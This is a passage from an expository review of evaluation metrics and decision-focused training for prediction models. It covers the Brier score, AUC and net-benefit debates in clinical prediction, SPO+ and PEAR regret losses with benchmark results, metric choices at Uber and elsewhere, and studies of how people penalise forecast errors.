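If a model gives 80% of patients a risk below 5%, its AUC puts 80% of the weight on thresholds below 5%, even if no doctor would treat at such a low risk. The weights are different for a model with more spread-out predictions, so comparing the two models' AUCs amounts to evaluating each model for a different group of doctors, with different treatment thresholds.

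AUC makes more sense when capacity is limited. A hospital with eight intensive-care beds must find the eight patients who need them most, and the cut-off depends on who else is ill. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for such choices when the number of places isn't known in advance.

### The dispute over the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argued that researchers shouldn't use the Brier score to decide whether a test or model is fit for clinical use. In one of their examples, cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of surgical patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless and missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so a low risk threshold for removing them, such as 5%, is appropriate. A sensitive test detects 95% of patients with spread but also flags 50% of the others, while a specific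 test detects 50% and flags 5% of the others.

| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.410 | 0.140 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 5% | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 20% | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The specific test has a much better Brier score, although most surgeons would want the sensitive one. These scores count a positive result as a prediction of 100% and a negative result as 0%. Using the actual risk after each result narrows the gap, to 0.139 for the sensitive test and 0.117 for the specific one, but doesn't reverse it. The specific test still scores better because the sensitive test has lower regret only at thresholds below 20%, and four-fifths of the range from 0 to 100% lies above that.

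The same thing can happen with a single patient. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example, taken from earlier work, in which the true risk is 10%. A prediction of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, better than the 0.1125 for a prediction of 25%. But only the 0% prediction would mislead a doctor with a threshold of 5%. Hoessly also warns against comparing Brier scores across populations. If every patient's risk is 50%, even perfect predictions have an expected score of 0.25.

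Assel and colleagues weren't against the Brier score in general, and had used it themselves early in model development. Flores and colleagues accept their complaint about implausible thresholds but conclude that the remedy is to average over a narrower range. If the plausible thresholds run from a to b, the average regret is

[mean of (y − p\*)² − mean of (y − y\*)²] / (2(b − a))

where y is the outcome and p the predicted probability. The asterisk means that any value below a becomes a and any value above b becomes b. Nobody in the range would act differently on a prediction of 1% than on one of 4% if the lowest plausible threshold is 5%, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. In the lymph-node example, any average over thresholds from 5% to 20% favours the sensitive test. When Flores and colleagues repeated the 2017 comparisons with their bounded score, its rankings closely followed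 those of net benefit at 5%.

They also applied it to the decision to prescribe tamoxifen, a drug that helps to prevent breast cancer. Recommended risk thresholds for prescribing it range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. The tuned model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best bounded score between 1.66% and 3%, 0.000545 against 0.000662. This result is unsurprising given the tuning, and a single dataset can't show how often rankings reverse. Still, a developer who relied on the ordinary score would have discarded the best model for this decision.

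Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, propose asking physicians for a full distribution of thresholds instead of using a range with equal weights. Flores and colleagues object that practitioners can't easily supply or justify the spread of such a distribution, whereas choosing the two endpoints of a range requires only the judgement that decision curves already need.

One can also average net benefit over thresholds, but this weights the same errors differently than the Brier score does. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that net benefit and the regret behind the Brier score always select the same model at a single threshold but can disagree when averaged over several. In net benefit, finding an ill patient is worth 1 at every threshold. In the Brier score, a miss has weight 1 − t at threshold t, so it counts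 1.8 times as much at 10% as at 50%.

Which set of costs is more realistic depends on why thresholds differ. Flores and colleagues consider patients who agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. The value of treating an ill patient then falls as the threshold rises, as it does in the Brier score. Millard and colleagues find that neither set of costs holds in general, and they recommend working out the costs for each clinical case. In prostate cancer screening, for example, older men have fewer years of life to gain from a biopsy and a higher risk of complications, and the benefit and the risk needn't change at the same rate with age. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) offers a rescaled average as a complement to decision curves.

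*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) averages net benefit over the whole range of thresholds, which is harder to defend. At a threshold of 99%, one false alarm cancels out the benefit of finding 99 ill patients, so a few errors at thresholds that nobody uses can outweigh everything else in the average.

The two sides disagree less than the title of the 2017 paper suggests. Both need a clinician to say which thresholds are plausible, and they differ mainly on whether to summarise performance across that range in one number or look at the curve.

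### Which measures to report

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for models that predict whether a patient has or will develop a condition. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the guidance in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

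They applied two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no other predictions have a better expected value than the correct probabilities. It should also have a clear focus, either describing the predictions purely statistically or weighing errors by their costs. Seventeen measures met both criteria, including AUC, the Brier score, log loss and net benefit, and fourteen met only one. The F1 score met neither. It combines the share of flagged patients who are ill with the share of ill patients who are flagged, and ignores healthy patients whom the model correctly did not flag.

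| Advice | Measures |
|---|---|
| Report | AUC; a calibration plot; net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of expected cost; a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the condition |
| Acceptable but not essential | Brier score, log loss and related measures; single-number summaries of calibration; the shares of ill and healthy patients classified correctly, if reported together |
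| Avoid | Accuracy, F1 and five other summaries of yes-or-no answers; two alternatives to AUC that cover only part of the picture; mean absolute error of the probabilities; the gap between the average predictions for ill and healthy patients |

Mean absolute error is a poor way to score risk predictions because, as the previous section explained, it rewards predicting the median. If a patient's risk is 30%, the median outcome is "healthy", so a model can lower its expected error by predicting 0% instead of 30%.

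Van Calster and colleagues showed the danger of improper measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX predicted too few cancers. Recalibrating it improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. But accuracy at a threshold of 10% fell from 79% to 69%, because more women now had predictions above the threshold, so anyone judging by accuracy would have kept the worse probabilities. Net benefit barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444. The reported rates imply that the recalibrated model found 13 more cancers and raised 105 more false alarms, or about eight false alarms for each additional cancer found, just under the nine that a threshold of 10% allows.

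Andrew Vickers, who co-developed decision curve analysis, co-wrote both this guidance and the 2017 critique, so the guidance's support for net benefit isn't independent. Its support for AUC is also harder to reconcile with Hand's result. Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUC only as a measure of how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones, and say that no AUC, however high, establishes that a model is useful.

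### What the theory takes for granted

To use the threshold rule, someone must know how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries suggested that thresholds from 5% to 40% were plausible. At 5%, a miss counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 40%, only 1.5 times. A range this wide can easily include a threshold at which the ranking of two models reverses.

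The theory also assumes that, at a given threshold, all misses are equally harmful and all false alarms are equally harmful. Assel and colleagues acknowledge that net benefit is limited because, apart from differences in preference, it doesn't account for important differences between patients in how much treatment helps or harms them. A model that predicts illness perfectly may still be a poor guide to care if the patients at the highest risk respond least to treatment.

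Decisions also have to be independent, which they aren't when patients compete for beds, and the share of patients who are ill has to stay the same. Suppose a clinic where only 1% of patients are ill uses models A and B, and each model flags the same proportions of ill and healthy patients as before. A's net benefit falls to −0.017, worse than treating no one, while B's is 0.004. Recalibrating A for the new clinic could fix this, but no one could tell from its original score that it needed recalibrating.

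Finally, the calculations assume that doctors treat every patient above the threshold and no one below it. Doctors may not follow a model so closely, and its errors may affect how they respond. Of A's 300 flags, 210 are false alarms, compared with 10 of B's 60. If doctors grew tired of A's false alarms and ignored half of its flags at random, its net benefit would fall from 0.067 to 0.033. If they followed all of B's flags, B would then be better even at a threshold of 10%, with a net benefit of 0.049.

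## Training models on the cost of decisions

A delivery company planning its day must choose among thousands of possible routes and needs a predicted travel time for every road, whereas a doctor deciding on a biopsy has two options and one probability to compare with a threshold. Companies often handle such planning in two stages, which researchers call predict-then-optimise. A model first predicts the travel times from facts available beforehand, such as the weather. A solver, a program that searches for the plan with the shortest total travel time, then uses the predictions as if they were correct. Developers normally train the model on squared error or a similar loss, which does not depend on the plans the solver will choose from.

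A smaller prediction error sometimes leads to a worse plan. Suppose a driver can take the coast road, which will take 10 minutes, or the hill road, which will take 11. Predictions of 14 and 15 minutes are both far off, but they put the roads in the right order, so the driver takes the coast road. Predictions of 10.6 and 10.4 minutes are both close, but a driver who follows them takes the slower hill road.

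In many planning problems, a larger prediction error doesn't always lead to a worse decision. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a limited capacity. Overrating an item that already belongs in the best set adds to the prediction error without changing the choice, but a small error about two items of nearly equal value can change it.

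### Using regret as the loss

Decision-focused learning trains the model on the cost of the resulting plan. For each past day, the computer predicts the costs, runs the solver on those predictions and uses the recorded costs to work out what the chosen plan would really have cost. The loss is that plan's regret compared with the cheapest plan in hindsight, and training aims to make the average regret small. If c is the list of true costs, ĉ the list of predicted costs, w(c) the cheapest plan at costs c, and c·w the total cost of plan w, then

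regret = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c)

The usual training procedure doesn't work with this loss. It relies on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each prediction changes. If the model lowers its prediction for the coast road from 10.6 to 10.5 minutes, the solver still picks the hill road and the regret is still 1 minute. The regret drops to zero only when the prediction falls below 10.4. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so it never indicates which way to adjust the model. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows that the same is true whenever costs add up linearly and the solver chooses among a finite number of candidate plans.

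Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, got round this with a substitute loss called SPO+:

SPO+ = max over all plans w of [(c − 2ĉ)·w] + 2ĉ·w(c) − c·w(c)

To see where this comes from, take the regret, subtract twice the predicted cost of the chosen plan, and add it back:

regret = (c − 2ĉ)·w(ĉ) + 2ĉ·w(ĉ) − c·w(c)

Replacing the first term with its largest value over all plans never lowers the total. Replacing w(ĉ) with w(c) in the second term never lowers it either, because w(ĉ) is the lowest-cost plan at the predicted costs. Together, these replacements give SPO+, so SPO+ is never smaller than the regret. SPO+ is also convex in the predictions, so if the model is linear, training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

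For the two roads, SPO+ simplifies to max(0, 1 − 2g), where g is the predicted time for the hill road minus the predicted time for the coast road.

| Predictions (coast, hill) | Sum of squared errors | Road chosen | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 15 minutes | 32 | Coast | 0 | 0 |
| 10.6 and 10.4 minutes | 0.72 | Hill | 1 | 1.4 |

To work out how to adjust the predictions, the computer runs the solver on 2ĉ − c, which doubles the model's errors. Predictions of 10.6 minutes for the coast road and 10.4 for the hill road become 11.2 and 9.8, so the solver picks the hill road. The computer compares that choice with the road that is actually best, then lowers the coast prediction and raises the hill prediction by the same amount. Steps of 0.2 minutes would change the predictions to 10.4 and 10.6, and then to 10.2 and 10.8. The first step is enough to correct the choice, but SPO+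 reaches zero only when the predicted gap is at least half the true one, which leaves a margin for error.

When a model's predictions make several plans tie for best, Elmachtoub and Grigas define its regret by the tied plan with the highest actual cost. Otherwise, a model that predicted a cost of zero for every road would make all plans tie, and it would have no regret if the solver happened to pick the best one.

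### Removing errors that don't affect the plan

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, start instead from squared error, whose gradient is proportional to the prediction error, ĉ − c. They proved that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the regret can be found by removing the parts of this error that can't move the plan within its constraints and rescaling the rest according to how sharply the total cost curves in each direction. Their method, PEAR (Projected Error As Regret-gradient), calculates this gradient directly.

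Suppose a company splits its vans between the coast road and the hill road. The two shares must add up to 1, so only the difference between the predicted travel times affects the decision. Subtracting the average error from each error removes the part that doesn't matter. If the actual times are 10 minutes by the coast road and 11 by the hill road, predictions of 14 and 15 have errors of 4 and 4. Subtracting the average leaves 0 and 0, so training has nothing to correct. Predictions of 10.6 and 10.4 have errors of 0.6 and −0.6, which average zero, so the whole error remains and training corrects it.

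The theorem applies only when the total cost curves, as it does for an investor whose risk rises with the square of each holding. Total travel time is linear in the shares, so PEAR adds a small penalty on their squares, which makes vans shift gradually from one road to the other. This only partly solves the problem of flat regions, because every van still takes the same road when the predictions for the two roads are far apart. Lee and colleagues therefore add back some of the discarded error on linear problems. PEAR is thus partly a rule of thumb for routing, and its results there matter more than the theorem.

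### Why squared error is sometimes enough

A route's expected travel time is the sum of the expected times on its roads, so a solver that minimises it needs only the mean for each road, which is what squared error trains a model to predict. If the model can represent the true relationship and has enough data, training on squared error leads to the best possible plans given the available information. Liu adds that a model trained this way can also learn more efficiently in this case, because training on regret discards much of the information in the data.

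The case for decision-focused learning is strongest when the model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the true relationship, because training can then keep the unavoidable errors where they don't affect the choice. Liu gives an example with two routes, one with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on a feature x, such as the weather. The best choice switches at about x = 1. A straight line fitted by squared error follows the data fairly well overall but puts the switch at x = 4, so it leads to the wrong choice between those two points. A line that fits the data much worse but puts the switch in the right place gives nearly optimal decisions.

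SPO+ can fail even when squared error works. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that SPO+ leads to the best plans if the costs vary symmetrically around their mean and meet some technical conditions, but they also gave an example with asymmetric costs in which it doesn't. Travel times are seldom symmetric. Suppose the coast road always takes 10 minutes, while the hill road takes 9 minutes on 80% of days and 20 minutes on the rest, an average of 11.2. If nothing distinguishes the days in advance, the coast road is the better choice. But the gradient of SPO+ is the same size whether a road is faster by 1 minute or by 10, so the many days when the hill road is slightly faster outweigh the few when it is much slower. The expected SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts that the hill road is half a minute faster. Drivers who followed that model would lose an average of 1.2 minutes per trip compared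 with taking the coast road, which a model trained with squared error would recommend.

Predicting the mean travel time isn't enough for someone with a deadline, like the traveller to the airport. For a driver with 15 minutes to get to a meeting, a road that always takes 14 minutes is safer than one that takes 10 minutes on 80% of days and 20 minutes on the rest, although the second has a lower mean, 12 minutes. Sometimes predicting a quantile instead is enough, but Liu cites problems of ordering several products in which no single prediction of demand for each product leads to the best order.

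### What the benchmarks found

Many comparisons use a test by Elmachtoub and Grigas in which a vehicle crosses a grid of 25 junctions and 40 roads. A linear model predicts the cost of each road from five features. The true costs come from raising a combination of those features to a power, called the degree. The linear model is correct at degree 1 and badly misspecified at degree 8. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's results, training on squared error did about as well as training on SPO+ at degrees 1 and 2, and slightly better when the costs also varied at random. SPO+ was generally the best method at higher degrees. However, a random forest, a more flexible model that averages many decision trees, did about as well once it had 5,000 training cases. Developers whose linear model fits badly can therefore also try a more flexible one.

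Mandi and colleagues tested eleven methods, including ordinary training, on seven tasks, and no method was best on all of them. On the grid, squared error had the lowest regret at degree 1, but all but one of the decision-focused methods beat it at degree 8. On maps from the computer game Warcraft, where a neural network estimated the cost of crossing each square from an image, every decision-focused method that they could run did better than squared error, and the gap grew with the size of the map.

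The other tasks were less favourable to decision-focused methods. In choosing a portfolio, squared error did very well. SPO+ beat it slightly except at degree 1, and four other decision-focused methods did worse than squared error. In scheduling jobs around Irish electricity prices, SPO+ was among the best methods, but four others did worse than ordinary training. SPO+ was the most consistent decision-focused method overall. A developer who picked one of the others without testing it could easily have got worse decisions than squared error would have given.

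Lee and colleagues repeated the grid test in 2026 with 1,000 training cases and no random variation in the costs. The table gives the regret as a percentage of the cost of the best routes, averaged over five runs.

| Degree | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 1.97% | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| 6 | 6.56% | 2.28% | 2.14% |
| 8 | 15.43% | 4.40% | 4.25% |

For a trip that takes an hour by the best route, squared error and PEAR differ by about one second at degree 2 and nearly seven minutes at degree 8. The gap between PEAR and SPO+ is small compared with the variation between runs, so these results support training on decisions much more strongly than they support choosing PEAR over SPO+.

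PEAR had a clearer lead on a knapsack problem with 100 items. At degree 8, with random variation of up to 10% in the values, regret was 2.33% for squared error, 0.81% for SPO+ and 0.49% for PEAR. With variation of up to 50%, these figures rose to 3.24%, 1.77% and 1.58%. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because regret compares each plan with one chosen with the actual values known, and no model can predict random variation.

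Lee and colleagues also tested PEAR on real share prices from 2010 to 2024, with a model that predicted returns for about 100 large American companies. PEAR's regret was 85.4%, compared with 90.8% for squared error, and its simulated portfolios earned 59% a year rather than 38%. But PEAR's regret varied by about 7 percentage points between runs, which is more than the gap between the two methods. The reported returns also imply a test period of only about two years, which is short for judging an investment strategy.

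Training on decisions is usually slower because most methods run the solver repeatedly. For the scheduling task, Mandi and colleagues found that SPO+ and three other methods took almost 100 times as long as ordinary training for each pass through the data. Methods that mostly reused stored plans were much faster. On Lee and colleagues' grid, training took 6 to 9 seconds with squared error, 24 to 38 with PEAR and 42 to 49 with SPO+. These differences would matter little to most developers.

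Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, train the model without running the solver. When costs are linear, doubling every predicted cost leaves the plan unchanged, and a wrong plan costs more when the true costs are large. Their loss is therefore a squared error that scales the true costs in each case to a standard size and gives more weight to cases where they were large. On the grid, their method trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused alternatives, with lower regret at degree 1 and competitive regret at higher degrees. On portfolios, the differences between methods were smaller.

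### A model built for one decision

To calculate regret, developers must know which plans are possible and how much each would have cost. Nearly all the methods that Mandi and colleagues reviewed assume that only the costs are uncertain, not the constraints. If a bridge might be closed, the plan with the lowest predicted cost may be impossible. Cost records can also be incomplete. For example, a delivery company may have travel times only for the roads its vans took. Some projects have too little data to benefit from decision-focused learning. In earlier work on preferred delivery routes, some of the same researchers saw no advantage from it, which they attributed to having fewer than 200 training cases.

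A model trained for one decision may be a poor guide to another. Suppose a train that always takes 12 minutes becomes available alongside the two roads. A driver who sees predictions of 14 minutes for the coast road and 15 for the hill road takes the train and loses 2 minutes compared with the coast road. A driver who sees predictions of 10.6 and 10.4 takes the hill road and loses 1 minute. The first pair of predictions is better for choosing between the roads but worse when the train is also an option.

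Lee and colleagues observed this when they moved the start and end of the route after training. The decision-focused methods got much worse, though PEAR declined less than the others. Squared error held up best. They suggest that the other methods had memorised good routes instead of learning what each road costs. Squared error also held up best when they allowed portfolios to bet on falling prices. But its performance fell more than PEAR's when they reduced the capacity of the knapsack, so training for accurate predictions isn't always safer when the task changes.

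The predictions can also become useless as estimates. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, plot the costs predicted by different methods for a shortest-path problem. Training with squared error gives predictions distributed much like the true costs, while SPO+ and two other decision-focused methods give predictions far from the true costs. A dispatcher could still use such a model to choose a route but not to tell a customer when the van will arrive. Yang and colleagues propose keeping an ordinary model and letting decision-focused training change each prediction by at most a fixed percentage. With a limit of 10%, a prediction of 30 minutes would stay between 27 and 33. The limit reduces the damage to other uses but also restricts how far training can improve the plan.

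Benchmarks can't show whether the assumed costs are the ones that users care about. On the grid, the researchers make up the cost of each road and define the best route as the one with the lowest total. Zero regret therefore doesn't show that the route suits a driver who would accept a longer trip to avoid a narrow road, or that drivers will follow it. Lee and colleagues' portfolio test uses real share prices, but it still assumes that every investor has the same fixed aversion to risk. Learning people's actual costs is a separate task. A model trained on the wrong costs may no longer provide accurate travel times that drivers could have used to choose their own routes.

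## Which measures developers use, and why

Developers who know how much harm a wrong decision causes can train a model to minimize that harm, or at least evaluate the model by it, but most published work reports simpler measures.

### What published papers report

Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, list the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine learning conference, compared with 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, and 33.6% at CHIL, which covers health. At CHIL, 78.8% of papers reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

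The health researchers may prefer AUC more out of tradition than because it suits the decisions at hand. Psychophysicists and radiologists first adopted the measure, and it suits choices in which places are limited. Flores and colleagues had a stronger model reread the papers with classifiers, and the results suggested that nearly all the decisions were independent of one another. They left this result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning.

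Flores and colleagues checked only "a handful" of papers by hand, but found that the model had reported accuracy and AUC well. The figures for the Brier score are less reliable, because the model had to end with a summary in a fixed format, and the list of permitted metric names did not include the Brier score or net benefit. The list did include mean squared error and cross-entropy, which are the Brier score and log loss under other names, but the model could easily have left out some Brier scores.

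*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* reports an older count, which covers forecasts of numbers rather than categories. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology and found 208 articles that summarised forecasts by an average error. He also collected four surveys of businesses and other organisations. The table shows the share of articles or organisations that used each measure. Rows can add up to more than 100% because some used several.

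| | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, 2008 | 85% | 25% | 8% |
| Business survey, 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| Business survey, 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| Business survey, 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| Business survey, 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

When squared error was the norm in journals, fewer than one in ten surveyed businesses used it. Gneiting presumes that businesses favour percentage error because they mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which can't be negative. But percentage error is biased towards forecasts that are too low, so a shop that ordered stock using the best-scoring forecast would tend to run out.

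Journal papers are a poor guide to business practice because they contain what researchers report to each other. Counting papers can't show which measure a company used to decide whether to release a product, or whether anyone used the model. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of people who evaluate text-generating systems, most of them academics, in which 77% did so mainly to report results in papers. Companies' own documents are better evidence about products, although companies choose which projects to write about.

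### How Uber judges arrival times

The ride-hailing company Uber has published accounts of its arrival-time predictions for 15 years. In a 2011 blog post, *When Google ETAs Fail…*, its engineers measured accuracy by mean squared error. They also noted that some ways of shortening riders' waits could make the predictions less accurate.

By 2022, Uber was using mean absolute error to measure the accuracy of its travel-time predictions. It had built DeepETA, a neural network that corrects the travel time from a routing engine, which adds up the expected times for each stretch of road. To justify replacing the older model, DeepETA had to reduce the mean absolute error significantly, respond within a few milliseconds and work for all of Uber's businesses worldwide.

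The full paper on the system, by Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues (2022), in *DeeprETA*, shows that its developers knew that one number wouldn't suit everyone. Calculating a fare requires the mean travel time, while the times that users see may call for quantiles. They therefore trained the model on an adjustable version of Huber loss:

- ω × Huber loss if the predicted time is too long
- (1 − ω) × Huber loss if the predicted time is too short

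With ω = 0.2, for example, a minute late would count four times as much as a minute early. Hu and colleagues say this is useful because being late is worse than being early, but they don't report which value Uber used.

The model's launch criteria had no such adjustment. In a two-week test on live requests, Uber compared DeepETA with the older model on the mean, median and 95th percentile of the absolute error. DeepETA's mean error was 2.7% lower for rides and 2.9% lower for deliveries, and the other two measures were 3% to 5% lower. All three measures treat early and late arrivals alike, so a model that gave more weight to lateness could score worse on them. In the earlier airport example, showing 60 minutes instead of 45 raises the mean absolute error from 9.5 to 15.5 minutes, although it is much better for a traveller who minds lateness eight times as much as waiting.

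Uber has since rebuilt the traffic forecasts that its arrival-time models depend on. *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer* (Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal, 2026) describes the new system, DeepETT, which predicts the mean travel time for each of about 100 million road segments. The routing engine adds these predictions up, and separate models still refine the total before riders see it. The team used squared error for segments and absolute error for whole trips, and warned that segment error can fall while trip error rises. One reason is that the segment means add up to the mean trip time, while predicting the median minimizes absolute error.

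The team considered training on trip outcomes with route-finding inside the training loop, an approach close to the decision-focused methods in the previous section. They rejected it because it would have meant rebuilding a mature routing engine. At first, the better traffic forecasts made the final arrival-time estimates less accurate, because the forecasts drifted out of calibration in the week after each retraining. Continuous correction from live data solved this. In a worldwide trial, arrival-time estimates for long trips became 6% more accurate, and the value of bookings rose by an estimated $100 million a year. Cirit and colleagues don't report how often riders arrived late.

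### How a vague aim becomes a target

Uber at least predicts something that riders care about. Many teams start with a vaguer aim and have to decide what to predict.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a project at an American technology company, where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist during six months of fieldwork. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The team first defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions. It then turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that dealers rarely financed anyone with a score below 500, so the team finally set out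 to predict whether a person's score was above 500.

Many people had credit scores between 476 and 525, and the models did little better than chance for this group. The company halted the project. A business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of poor credit from another, which was a problem with the final target rather than the original aim. None of the definitions included whether the borrower would get a good loan.

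*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes similar compromises, based on interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. They were often flexible about whether a target captured the intended concept but strict about how well a model could predict it. One continued with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7. Another, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict from the available data. That project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have been more cautious about a model for clinical use.

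In Brazil, a team spent 15 months building a system to sort citizens' proposals to the government by theme. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria for the project. The team had written down only 38 of these, and none of the 17 criteria for the project's success. The team took its themes from an official vocabulary, which a government director described as the language of the administration rather than of citizens. It switched from grouping similar proposals to predicting these themes partly because it could then calculate metrics. But nobody set a score that the system had to reach or evaluated whether it was useful. Ferreira was an engineer on the team, which gave the researchers unusually good access but also meant that the study examined Ferreira's own decisions.

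van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models. Seventeen described collecting feedback from users, although several doubted that a thumbs up or down was informative. Some had turned vague words into more specific ones, such as "useful" into "saves money or improves quality". But one team chose the F1 score because it was "the easiest way to have one number" for colleagues who didn't necessarily know what F1 was.

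Formal methods don't yet help developers much in choosing what to predict. According to *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026), a review of such methods, GR4ML breaks a goal down into questions but gives no formal guidance on which prediction task would answer them. The interviews and case studies are too few to show how often teams end up with a poor target, but they show how it can happen without anyone intending it.

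### Which reasons justify the defaults

Mathematical convenience is a good reason for choosing a training loss, because smooth losses such as squared error are much easier to train on than accuracy or regret. But evaluation doesn't require gradients, so convenience doesn't justify using the same measure there. It also doesn't justify treating early and late errors alike in training, since Hu and colleagues trained their model on about 1.4 billion requests with a loss that can penalize the two kinds of error differently.

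Researchers also need to compare their models with published ones, which is a good reason to report a standard metric in a paper but a weak reason to build a product around it. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees led a team that built an essay-scoring tool for schools and adopted the most prominent metric in the literature, a measure of agreement called quadratic weighted kappa. The resulting model almost never gave the top mark, and some students submitted dozens of attempts trying to get it. The team then changed the metric. None of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees ran comprehensive benchmark suites to evaluate their products, though some used public rankings to choose which models to try.

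Standard metrics can also mislead developers about which model is better for the business. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) is a case study of reducing false alarms in industry. In that study, models tuned for AUC looked better on standard metrics, but these metrics reflected the business results poorly, while metrics based on the project's requirements reflected them well. Even so, two models that met the project's targets in testing missed them on later data, so developers needed realistic tests as well as better metrics.

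The best argument for using average error is that a system has many users, and its developers don't know how much different errors matter to each of them. Uber uses the same predictions to set fares, match drivers with riders and tell people how long they will wait. If some users mind early arrivals more and others mind late ones more, treating the two alike is a reasonable compromise. This may be true of pickups, where a car can arrive before the rider is ready.

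But developers often know which error is worse without knowing by how much, and a rough guess can be enough, as in the airport example. The delivery company DoorDash trained its model with a custom loss function to improve predictions for unusually long deliveries, because orders that arrive much later than promised reduce trust and drive customers away. Developers can also provide different numbers for different uses, which Uber said DeepETA would make possible. Developers who don't know how harmful each error is are therefore justified in using a neutral measure only when they also can't tell which error is worse, or when the system can show only one number to people who need different ones.

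Developers also choose measures because the data arrive quickly. Uber learns how long a trip took as soon as it ends, but not whether the rider caught the train. Fast data are a good reason to monitor a system by its errors, and Uber needed them to correct the drift in DeepETT, but they don't show that the target is the right one. The car-loan team chose credit scores because it had them, and developers of recommender systems rely on clicks for much the same reason. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry publications, found considerably more evidence about technical performance than about effects on practitioners or businesses. If developers rarely measure such effects, they are unlikely to notice when an accurate system isn't helping.

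A firm's incentives explain its choice of measure but don't justify it to users. Hu and colleagues estimate that reducing errors by even a few per cent is worth tens of millions of dollars a year to Uber. The firm's interests can match users' interests, as at DoorDash, where customers can see that dinner is late and order elsewhere next time. People seeking car loans had no such influence, because the dealers were the paying customers. The problem can persist without a profit motive. The Brazilian team worked for a public participation platform with nothing to sell, but its system had little political priority, and the team depended on other organisations for the access it needed to deploy it.

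## Experiments on what people want from a prediction

Developers who adopt a standard error measure rarely check whether it penalizes the errors that users mind. Dietvorst ran 16 studies in which people made predictions, rated errors and chose between models. The results suggest that people care a great deal about whether a prediction is right and much less about how far off a wrong one is. Training on squared error instead favors many small errors over a few large ones.

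### A penalty that levels off

Dietvorst calls this preference diminishing sensitivity to error. If e is the size of an error, one penalty with this property is

P(e) = e^α, where α is between 0 and 1

With α = 1/2, the penalty is the square root of the error. The first minute of error adds 1 to the penalty, while the fifth adds only 0.24, raising it from 2 to 2.24. Setting α to 1 gives absolute error, and setting it to 2 gives squared error. As α approaches 0, all errors count almost equally. The formula is only an illustration, and people's actual penalties may have another shape.

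In the airport example, the best prediction changes from the median, 45 minutes, under absolute error to the mode, 40 minutes, under the square-root penalty. Dietvorst therefore hypothesised that people guess near the mode. His second hypothesis was that they guess only outcomes that can occur, such as 3 goals rather than 2.6, because the expected penalty forms an arch between two neighbouring possible outcomes and is lowest at one of them. His third was that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before, and his fourth was that people prefer models built with this diminishing sensitivity to error.

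### Where people place a guess

In the first study, 250 online workers read about a garden where 35 flowers had bloomed, each with zero to five spotted petals. They saw a chart of the counts and predicted how many spotted petals the next flower would have. Three further studies used flight departures, office lunches and product ratings. Dietvorst did not pay participants for accuracy, because any payment rule would have favoured a particular answer.

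| What people predicted | Mean | Median | Mode | Guesses within half a unit of the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted petals on the next flower | 3.2 | 4 | 5 | 68% |
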